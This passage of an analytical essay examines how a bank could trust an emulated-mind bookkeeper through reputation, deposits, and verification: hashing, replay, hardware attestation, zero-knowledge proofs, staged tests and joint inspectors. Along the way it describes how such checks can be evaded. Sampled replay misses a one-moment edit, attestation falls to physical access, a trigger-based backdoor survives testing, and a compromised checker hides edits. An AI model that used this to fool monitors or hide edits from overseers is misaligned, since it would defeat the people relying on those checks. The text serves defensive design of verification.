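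Hidden trade doesn't always strengthen incentives. In a two-period version of the model, Tadelis examines how much more clients pay a seller whose name has one past success than a seller with a new name. The larger this premium, the more reason an opportunistic seller has to work. Suppose good sellers succeed 90% of the time, opportunists who make no effort always fail, and both kinds are equally likely to buy a name. If 80% of sellers are good, secret trade raises the premium from 0.28 to 0.32 of the value of a success. If half are good, it lowers the premium from 0.58 to 0.41. Secret trade raises the premium only when the share of good sellers, multiplied by their success rate, is more than two-thirds.

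A hidden edit resembles the hidden sale of a firm's name. An owner who plans to change the bookkeeper's character next month has more reason to protect its name this month if clients will keep trusting the name afterwards. Other economists disagree about whether that reason would survive if clients could see the change. In *Observable Reputation Trading* (Hakenes and Peitz, 2007), clients see the sale and may leave, but good new owners buy from good old ones and keep the most valuable customers, so names still sell. In *Trademark Sales, Entry, and the Value of Reputation* (Marvel and Ye, 2008), trading names reduces what firms earn for good work while they are active, because part of the reward comes only when they sell. If new firms face high entry costs, banning the trade makes society better off.

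Unlike the clients in Tadelis's model, the bank can test the edited mind before trusting it with money. If disclosing an edit leads to a test and doesn't cancel the record, an owner who makes harmless edits keeps most of the name's value and still has a reason to protect it. Disclosure therefore seems worth having despite Tadelis's result. Tadelis also finds that more able sellers can't outbid less able ones for good names, so the bank shouldn't assume that whoever pays a lot for the bookkeeper's name will take good care of it.

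### Promising to keep one's word

Promising to always act the same way is wasteful when circumstances change. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) compares a firm known for always making high effort with a firm known for doing whatever it announces. When a customer trusts the firm and it makes high effort, it earns 1 in periods when high effort is cheap and loses 1 in periods when it is expensive. If the customer stays away and the firm makes low effort, the firm earns nothing.

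If effort is cheap 80% of the time, a firm that always makes high effort averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A firm that people trust to keep its word can announce high effort in cheap periods and low effort in expensive ones, and average 0.8. If effort is cheap only half the time, the averages are 0 and 0.5. When the chance of a cheap period is *p*, a reputation for always making high effort may bring in at most 2*p* − 1, or 0 if that is negative, while a reputation for honesty can bring in *p*.

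Staying unedited would be easy for the bookkeeper in most months, but harmful in a month when it fell ill or its software needed urgent repair. At the start of each month, it could announce whether it would stay unedited, and the bank could save its largest jobs for the months when the bookkeeper said it would. Nobody would have to list every possible emergency in advance. The record would also be simple, showing only whether each announcement came true.

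A promise to stay unmodified can arouse suspicion. Fudenberg and colleagues show that if a firm can always choose between high and low effort, customers may come to believe that any firm announcing high effort is probably an opportunist. Honest firms then avoid announcing it, so customers have no reason to change their minds, and everybody earns nothing. Clients might similarly distrust a bookkeeper that is keen to tell them it has not been tampered with.

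The problem goes away if firms sometimes have no choice, for example if a firm can make only high effort 1% of the time and only low effort another 1%. Honest firms must then sometimes make each announcement, so neither announcement can damage a firm's credibility beyond a certain point. If effort is cheap 80% of the time, a patient firm earns at least 0.778 per period in every equilibrium. Similarly, some emulations will run on machines that don't allow edits, and others will need repairs whether they want them or not, so clients will have innocent explanations for both a promise to stay unmodified and a refusal to make one.

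An honest bookkeeper might also promise an unedited month and then need an emergency repair. Fudenberg and colleagues find that a reputation for honesty can survive broken announcements like this if they are rare and if even honest firms sometimes make the wrong announcement by accident. The reputation could not survive an edit that removed the honesty itself, so the bank still needs whoever controls the files to make a promise backed by money.

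### How large a deposit

Suppose the owner could gain 100 by secretly editing the bookkeeper and would lose a reputation worth 20 if the bank found out. The bank catches a quarter of secret edits. On average, then, cheating costs the owner a quarter of the deposit plus a quarter of 20. For that to be at least 100, the deposit and the reputation must together be worth 400, so the deposit must be at least 380. In general,

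smallest deposit = gain from cheating / chance of getting caught − value of the lost reputation.

The last column below assumes, as in the earlier example, that locking up a deposit costs the owner 3% of it per period.

| Chance of getting caught | Smallest deposit | Cost of locking it up, per period |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 980 | 29.4 |
| 25% | 380 | 11.4 |
| 50% | 180 | 5.4 |
| 100% | 80 | 2.4 |

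Reputation accounts for only 20 of the 400 that the owner stands to lose. Better inspection helps much more. Raising the chance of detection from a quarter to a half saves the owner 6 per period, so both sides could gain if the better inspection costs less than that. If an owner who gets caught also has to return the 100, a deposit of 280 is enough.

Large deposits make inspection mistakes expensive. If the inspection wrongly reports an edit in 1% of periods, an honest owner loses another 4 per period on average. If the bank both judges the case and keeps the money, a deposit of 380 also gives it a good reason to find an edit that never happened. An independent arbiter should decide, even if the bank receives the money afterwards.

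### When refusing looks suspicious

As long as nobody can prove that they keep such a promise, refusing to make it reveals little, because a dishonest mind can make it as easily as an honest one. Once proof is available, reliable minds can use it to win business, much as honest people do in Frank's account when others can recognise a conscience, and clients start to question whether minds that don't offer proof are reliable.

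Suppose five bookkeepers have hidden edit rates of 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% and 9%, and each can prove its own rate at no cost. If they all stay silent, clients assume the average, 5%. The bookkeepers at 1% and 3% then have a reason to prove their rates. The remaining three average 7%, so the bookkeeper at 5% proves its rate as well. The last two average 8%, so the bookkeeper at 7% does the same, and clients correctly conclude that the one still silent is the worst.

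Refusing to make the promise is much weaker evidence of unreliability if reliable minds have other reasons to refuse. Suppose 80% of minds are reliable, and 10% of unreliable ones manage to make and prove the promise. If 90% of reliable minds also make and prove it, trust in a mind that refuses falls from 0.80 to 0.31. If the proof takes so many resources that only 30% of reliable minds offer it, trust falls only to 0.76.

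The most likely innocent reason for refusing to make the promise is expense. A newly created mind may own nothing it could put up as a deposit, and an old one may run on hardware that can't prove what software it is running. Others might refuse because they need regular medical adjustments, or because they don't want to bind a later self that may know better. A very scrupulous mind might refuse because it can't guarantee that nobody will break into its files. Treating all these minds as guilty would be unfair, and it would create the kind of pressure MacAskill worries about, where minds freeze their own characters just to find work.

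The bank should ask why a bookkeeper refuses and then remove the obstacle if it can. It could pay for the proof, accept a smaller deposit in return for a smaller fund, or ask for a looser promise. A bookkeeper that rejects resets but agrees to disclose every edit gives the bank little reason to worry. If a bookkeeper won't disclose edits even to an independent tester at the bank's expense, the bank has much better grounds for suspicion.

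## Checking that the promise is kept

Suppose the bookkeeper promises to stay unedited for a year and its owner puts down a deposit. These protect the bank only if the bank can detect a breach. The bookkeeper's sincere assurance isn't enough, so the bank needs evidence about the bookkeeper's files.

Companies that sell access to language models face a similar demand. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, concludes that it is feasible with current methods to prove which version of a model is running. An auditor could then tell whether it is the version that was tested or a changed one to which the results no longer apply. Most of the methods below come from this work, and nobody has tried them on an emulated brain.

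### What a fingerprint has to cover

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file of any size. Changing one number in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. If the bank keeps the fingerprint of a saved state it has tested, it can later confirm that the state is unchanged without storing a copy of the bookkeeper.

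That is enough for a night guard whose operator resets it to the same state every evening, but not for a bookkeeper that learns. A running brain changes at every step, so Tuesday's fingerprint will differ from Monday's even if nobody has edited it. Hu and colleagues propose that any change to a software agent's model, instructions, tools or memory should trigger a new evaluation and reset its reputation, but they leave open how fine-grained this rule should be. If it applied to every change in an emulation's memory, the reputation would reset many times a second.

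The bank can instead check how the bookkeeper changes. A computer follows fixed rules, so the bookkeeper's state on Tuesday depends only on the software, its state on Monday, and everything that entered the computation in between, including any random numbers. Fingerprints of the software and the Monday state, together with a complete log of inputs, therefore allow only one Tuesday state. If the bookkeeper is in any other state, somebody has interfered with it or the log is wrong.

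The fingerprint also has to cover the software's settings. Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal for checking commercial language models, has providers commit to their number formats, hidden instructions and word-choice rules as well as the model's weights. An emulation would have more settings to cover. Linssen and Koene warn that simulating a brain in time steps that are too long can make its cells fire together artificially, and that running a mind at low fidelity for a long time could damage it. An owner could therefore change the bookkeeper without editing its saved state, by running it with longer time steps or at lower fidelity.

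### Running the mind again

The most direct check is replay. Somebody loads Monday's state, feeds in the logged inputs and compares the resulting fingerprint with Tuesday's. The bank has to trust the log and whoever does the replay. A replay takes about as much computing as the original run, but it can finish sooner. If the operator saves the bookkeeper's state every day, 365 machines can replay a year in a day.

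Replay works only if the same inputs always give exactly the same result. Solberg explains in *Sable* (2026) that ordinary computer arithmetic doesn't guarantee this, because rounding errors depend on the order in which the machine adds numbers. In a language model, one changed word can change every later word, and an emulated brain might be just as sensitive. *DiFR* (2025) offers a way to check language models despite such differences, but a check that allows for rounding errors might also miss a small edit.

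Solberg avoids the problem by converting the model to whole-number arithmetic with fixed rounding rules. For one 32-billion-weight model, the converted version's next word matches the original's in only 86.3% of positions. Converting an emulation could likewise change its behavior, so an owner should convert the bookkeeper before it builds up a record.

To save money, the bank might replay only a random sample of the log. Sampling works well against a provider that secretly runs a cheaper model, because most of the computation is then wrong. But an edit can take a single moment, after which the edited mind runs normally. Suppose the log divides a year into a million segments and somebody made an edit in one of them. If the bank replayed 315 segments, the number of samples in one of Song's standard settings, it would have about a 0.03% chance of finding the edit. For a 90% chance, it would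 have to replay 900,000. Song acknowledges this kind of limit, noting that at the default thresholds, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every reply and still pass.

Other checks that take little computing deserve the same scrutiny. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports one that adds about 1% to the provider's computing. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof, but it examines only a few paths through the computation. The bank should ask whether such a check would detect one altered moment in a year.

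Alternatively, two operators who distrust each other could run the same mind and compare fingerprints every hour. If the fingerprints differ, the operators can find the first wrong step by repeatedly halving the disputed stretch, which takes about 20 halvings for a million steps. Running the mind twice doubles the cost, but the bank only needs one of the operators to be honest.

Replay may also harm the emulated mind. If emulations are conscious, somebody lives through the replayed year again, including its worst days, and the operator deletes that person when the check is over.

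### Hardware that vouches for its software

Attestation is a signed statement from hardware about which software it is running. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Part of the processor is sealed off from everything else on the computer, including the operating system. When a program starts there, the processor computes the program's fingerprint. The bank sends a fresh random number, and the processor returns a report containing the fingerprint and that number, signed with a secret key. The bank checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer and that the fingerprint belongs to a program it has approved. It also checks that the random number is the one it sent, so that nobody can reuse an old report.

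This goes further than checking a name or password, because an agent can present valid credentials while running a compromised model (*Who Governs the Machine?*, 2026). But the standard report covers only what the machine loaded at the start. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that a practical system must also cover what happens while the program runs.

One solution is to attest a program that supervises the mind. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), the hardware measures a safety program, which later loads an agent. The signed report includes a fingerprint of each request and its reply. For the bookkeeper, the supervising program could record which state it loads, log every input, refuse all edit commands, and sign the bookkeeper's latest fingerprint every hour. If its code is public, outsiders can check that it has no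 way to make an edit. *AI Identity* (2026) distinguishes attesting that a machine runs certain code from attesting that a particular model produced a particular output, and the bank would want both.

Attestation usually slows a program only slightly, but the bank has to trust the manufacturer and its handling of the keys. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that current systems are impractical for running the largest AI models, whose weights fill several terabytes. A human brain has very roughly 100 trillion connections, so an emulation that stored one byte for each would need about 100 terabytes.

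Researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated attestation. The bookkeeper's owner would normally have such access, and may also have the most to gain from an edit. The bank should therefore ask that the bookkeeper run in a building the owner doesn't control, inside an enclosure that records tampering.

### Proofs that keep the mind private

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a given program turned a given starting state into a given result, without revealing the state. Whoever runs the program does a large amount of extra computing to produce the proof, which is a file that anyone can check. The bank has to trust only the mathematics behind the proof and the software that checks it, not the owner or the chip manufacturer.

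Proofs have quickly become faster to produce. According to figures in *DiFR*, one system took about 2,646 seconds for each token, or fragment of a word, from a model with 7 billion weights. With another system and a 13-billion-weight model, a 2,000-token reply would have needed about 18 days of proving and 23 days of preparation. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which proves replies from a model with about 400 billion weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times what running the model takes. Solberg's system processes 4,096 tokens through a 32-billion-weight model and proves the result in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, at a cost of about 6.4 cents. This takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing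 the same tokens without a proof.

A 50-fold overhead is still a lot for a working mind. If the bookkeeper costs 100 a day to run, proving each day would cost another 5,000. The bank can't save money by asking for proofs only on important days, because somebody could make the edit on an unimportant one.

Proofs would also be harder to produce for emulations than for language models. Solberg's provider can commit to a model's fixed weights once and use that commitment for any number of proofs. An emulated brain changes as it learns, so each proof would have to cover those changes and start from the exact state in which the previous proof ended.

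Proofs don't automatically keep a model secret either. Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal the model's weights. If proofs exposed an emulated bookkeeper in the same way, strangers could run their own copies of it. FlashProve does hide the weights. A computer has verified the mathematics of its protocol, but Anthropic has only tested the programs that carry it out. Flaws in such programs can let someone forge a proof, as Trail of Bits, a security firm, did with proof software written by Google.

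| Method | Whom or what the bank must trust | Cost | Who can read the mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replay | The input log and whoever replays it | About one extra run | Whoever replays it |
| Two rival operators | At least one of them | One extra run | Both operators |
| Attestation | The chip's maker and its physical security | Usually a small slowdown | Ideally nobody outside the chip |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the checking software | Roughly 70 to 95 extra runs in 2026 | Only whoever makes the proof |

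### Testing copies in staged situations

All four methods show whether somebody edited the bookkeeper, but not whether it is honest. An operator can test its honesty by starting copies from its latest state and putting each in a simulated office where stealing looks safe. This test can expose dishonesty from any source, including drift or an unrecorded edit.

The bank has to know that the owner didn't send a more honest mind to take the test. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) suggests preventing this with a proof that links the test result to a fingerprint of the language model that took it. The proof takes 16 to 131 seconds for a 512-token test of models with 0.125 to 13 billion weights.

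When the bank tests whether copies of the bookkeeper will steal, it has to vary the sum of money, the excuse for taking it, the colleagues and how tired the copy is. Copies that start from the same state and meet exactly the same situation will do the same thing, so 1,000 identical tests would give the bank only one result. Even if every copy resisted, the bank couldn't conclude that the bookkeeper would steal less than 0.3% of the time, the usual 95% upper limit after 1,000 trials without a failure.

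Some dishonest minds will still pass the tests. Linssen and Koene note that people may fake their answers, and suggest questions that reveal inconsistency and exaggeration. They consider even a comprehensive set of tests necessary but not sufficient for judging an emulation's fidelity. Hu and colleagues cite language models that behaved well until a particular trigger appeared, and later safety training did not remove this behavior. An editor might similarly make the bookkeeper dishonest only when it sees one customer's name, and thousands of tests without that name would not reveal the dishonesty.

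Staged tests can still deter a mind that knows about them, as long as it can't tell them from real life. Suppose nine out of ten apparent chances to steal are tests, and a real theft gains 100. Before counting any penalty, an attempt gains 10 on average, so stealing is a losing bet if the bookkeeper and its copies would lose more than about 11 when it fails a test. But to run these tests, the operator repeatedly deceives copies that may be people and then deletes them, which Bradley and Saad would count among the wrongs done to Emma.

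### Inspectors inside a shared program

Shulman proposed joint inspection teams for treaties between countries, but such a team could also inspect a single mind. The bank and the owner would each choose an emulation they trust and run both inside a shared open-source program with access to the bookkeeper. The inspectors could read the bookkeeper's state and input log, question copies of it, and send out one of three words: "unchanged", "changed" or "unclear".

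In Shulman's design, the team members jointly examine the sensory feeds that reach them. This matters because an operator who can stage an office for the bookkeeper can also stage an inspection for the inspectors. Any inspector can raise the alarm alone, so a single honest one is enough to expose an edit. But a dishonest inspector could also raise a false alarm, so the contract would need to specify who investigates.

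Checking whether anybody had edited the inspectors would be easy, because the operator resets them to the same state before every inspection and a fingerprint of that state is enough. The inspectors could also judge things that a fingerprint can't show, such as whether the owner has spent months steering what the bookkeeper reads. But reading honesty directly from an emulated brain would take knowledge that nobody has yet. The shared program also has to run on somebody's hardware, so the bank would still need attestation or another check on the machine.

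### What no fingerprint catches

If a thief edits the bookkeeper on Monday and the bank takes its first fingerprint on Tuesday, every later check will only confirm that the thief's version is unchanged. The charity could have helped by depositing a fingerprint with an outsider every month since the bookkeeper started. The bank could then check all nine years if it also had the matching saved states and input logs. If it had only the saved states, it could still test an old copy alongside the current one and look for differences.

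A fingerprint check also can't distinguish ordinary life from experiences the owner has staged to persuade the mind. For example, the owner could surround the bookkeeper for a subjective year with simulated colleagues who pad their expenses and prosper. Everything the bookkeeper learns arrives through its senses and goes into the log, so a replay reproduces the persuasion and ends with the correct fingerprint. An inspector might notice the persuasion by reading the log, and a contract could forbid it.

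Proof that one bookkeeper is unedited also doesn't rule out an edited copy running elsewhere with the same memories, voice and passwords. The bank can protect itself by requiring every message to come with a signed report that covers it, but a supplier who doesn't check could still deal with the edited copy. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes sensors that measure a data centre's power use. These sensors might reveal undeclared computing there, but they would not find a copy in a building nobody knew about.

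### How much a check raises trust

At a hidden edit rate of 0.1, the trust ceiling in the running example was 0.5, and the bank lost 5.50 on an average deal. Suppose a check catches 90% of edits before the next deal, and the bank stops dealing whenever the check raises an alarm. In 1,000 periods there are 100 edits, and the check catches 90. That leaves 910 periods without an alarm, 10 of which contain a missed edit. If alarms are equally common for minds that are already unreliable, the hidden edit rate when there is no alarm is 10/910, or about 0.011. The trust ceiling is then 1 − 0.011/0.2, or about 0.945.

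Now suppose there is a 5% chance each time that the checking system is compromised and catches nothing. It then catches 85.5% of edits on average. When no alarm is raised, the rate of hidden edits is 0.0145/0.9145, or about 0.016.

| Check | Hidden edit rate when no alarm sounds | Trust ceiling | Value of the deal at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100 | 0.50 | −5.50 |
| Catches 90% of edits | 0.011 | 0.945 | 3.85 |
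| Same, with a 5% chance of failure each time | 0.016 | 0.921 | 3.34 |

A permanent fault would do slightly more harm. If the bank starts with trust of 0.5 and a 5% chance that the checker is permanently broken, a long run of kept promises and no alarms brings trust to about 0.90. The bank can test for this fault by having an arbiter edit a spare copy to see whether the alarm sounds. If the alarm doesn't sound, the chance that the checker is broken rises from 5% to about 34%.

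Deliberate sabotage is much worse than a random fault, because whoever takes over the checker probably wants to hide an edit. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an intruder controls both the checker and the bookkeeper and is waiting for the large deal. The chance that the bank loses 100 is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.011, or about 0.060, which is above the limit of just under 0.048. The bank would lose about 1.35 on average by making the deal. Adding a second check with its own 5% chance of sabotage would make the deal worth about 3.6 on average, if the two risks were independent. The bank should therefore buy its checks from different suppliers and avoid giving one technician access to both.

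False alarms also matter, especially when edits are rare. Suppose the check wrongly reports an edit in 1% of the periods that don't contain one. At an edit rate of 0.1, about 91% of alarms are genuine, but at a rate of 0.001, only about 8% are. An alarm about a rarely edited mind is therefore a reason to retest the mind before dismissing it.

These figures also hold only if the check finishes before the next deal. If proving one day of the bookkeeper's life takes 50 days, the bank will learn of the edit long after the money has gone, unless it holds back large payments until the proof arrives.

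### The loss of privacy

Hu and colleagues defend constant monitoring of software agents partly by arguing that agents have no relevant privacy interests, but an emulated person would have them. Linssen and Koene note that outsiders could read an emulation's memories, experiences and mental states comparatively easily. Whoever runs a full replay gets all of these, along with a log of everything the bookkeeper's friends, doctors and clients said to it. Anyone who stole those files could blackmail the bookkeeper or run a copy of it.

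The bank can't solve this by checking only working hours, because a thief could edit the bookkeeper at the weekend. But the bank needs to know only that nobody did, not how the bookkeeper spent the weekend. An attested program or a zero-knowledge proof could confirm that Monday morning's state followed from Friday evening's without revealing anything in between. But Song points out that a provider's ability or inability to produce a proof may reveal something about the hidden computation. If the bookkeeper has a proof for every day except one Thursday, clients will wonder what happened that day. The contract could let an independent tester investigate the gap and tell clients only whether it matters.

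### Whether verification replaces reputation

Hu and colleagues want to find constraints that would make reputation unnecessary. This is realistic for narrow tasks. *Attestation is All You Need* describes AEGIS, a system that attests whether an AI agent's actions stay within limits derived from its authorised job. The bank could similarly block every payment to an unapproved supplier, whatever the bookkeeper's record. But a bookkeeper also has to decide which odd invoices to question and when to tell the auditors, and nobody can write a rule for every case.

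Where the bank relies on judgment, verification can protect a mind's reputation but can't replace it. For a newcomer, a perfect check shows only that it is the same unknown mind as yesterday, so the deal still loses money on average. If a mind has kept ten promises while covered by a perfect check, the bank can use the full trust level of 0.90, and the deal is worth taking. Staged tests can replace part of a record, because copies can face years' worth of temptations in an afternoon, but real clients will create situations the testers didn't think of.

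Very good verification could even weaken a mind's incentive to protect its reputation, because observers tend to dismiss lapses when they think the mind's good character is fixed, as Cripps and colleagues found. A bank that can prove nobody has edited its bookkeeper should therefore agree with it on a penalty for each broken promise, so that the bookkeeper has a reason to keep its promises even when a lapse would barely change the bank's opinion.
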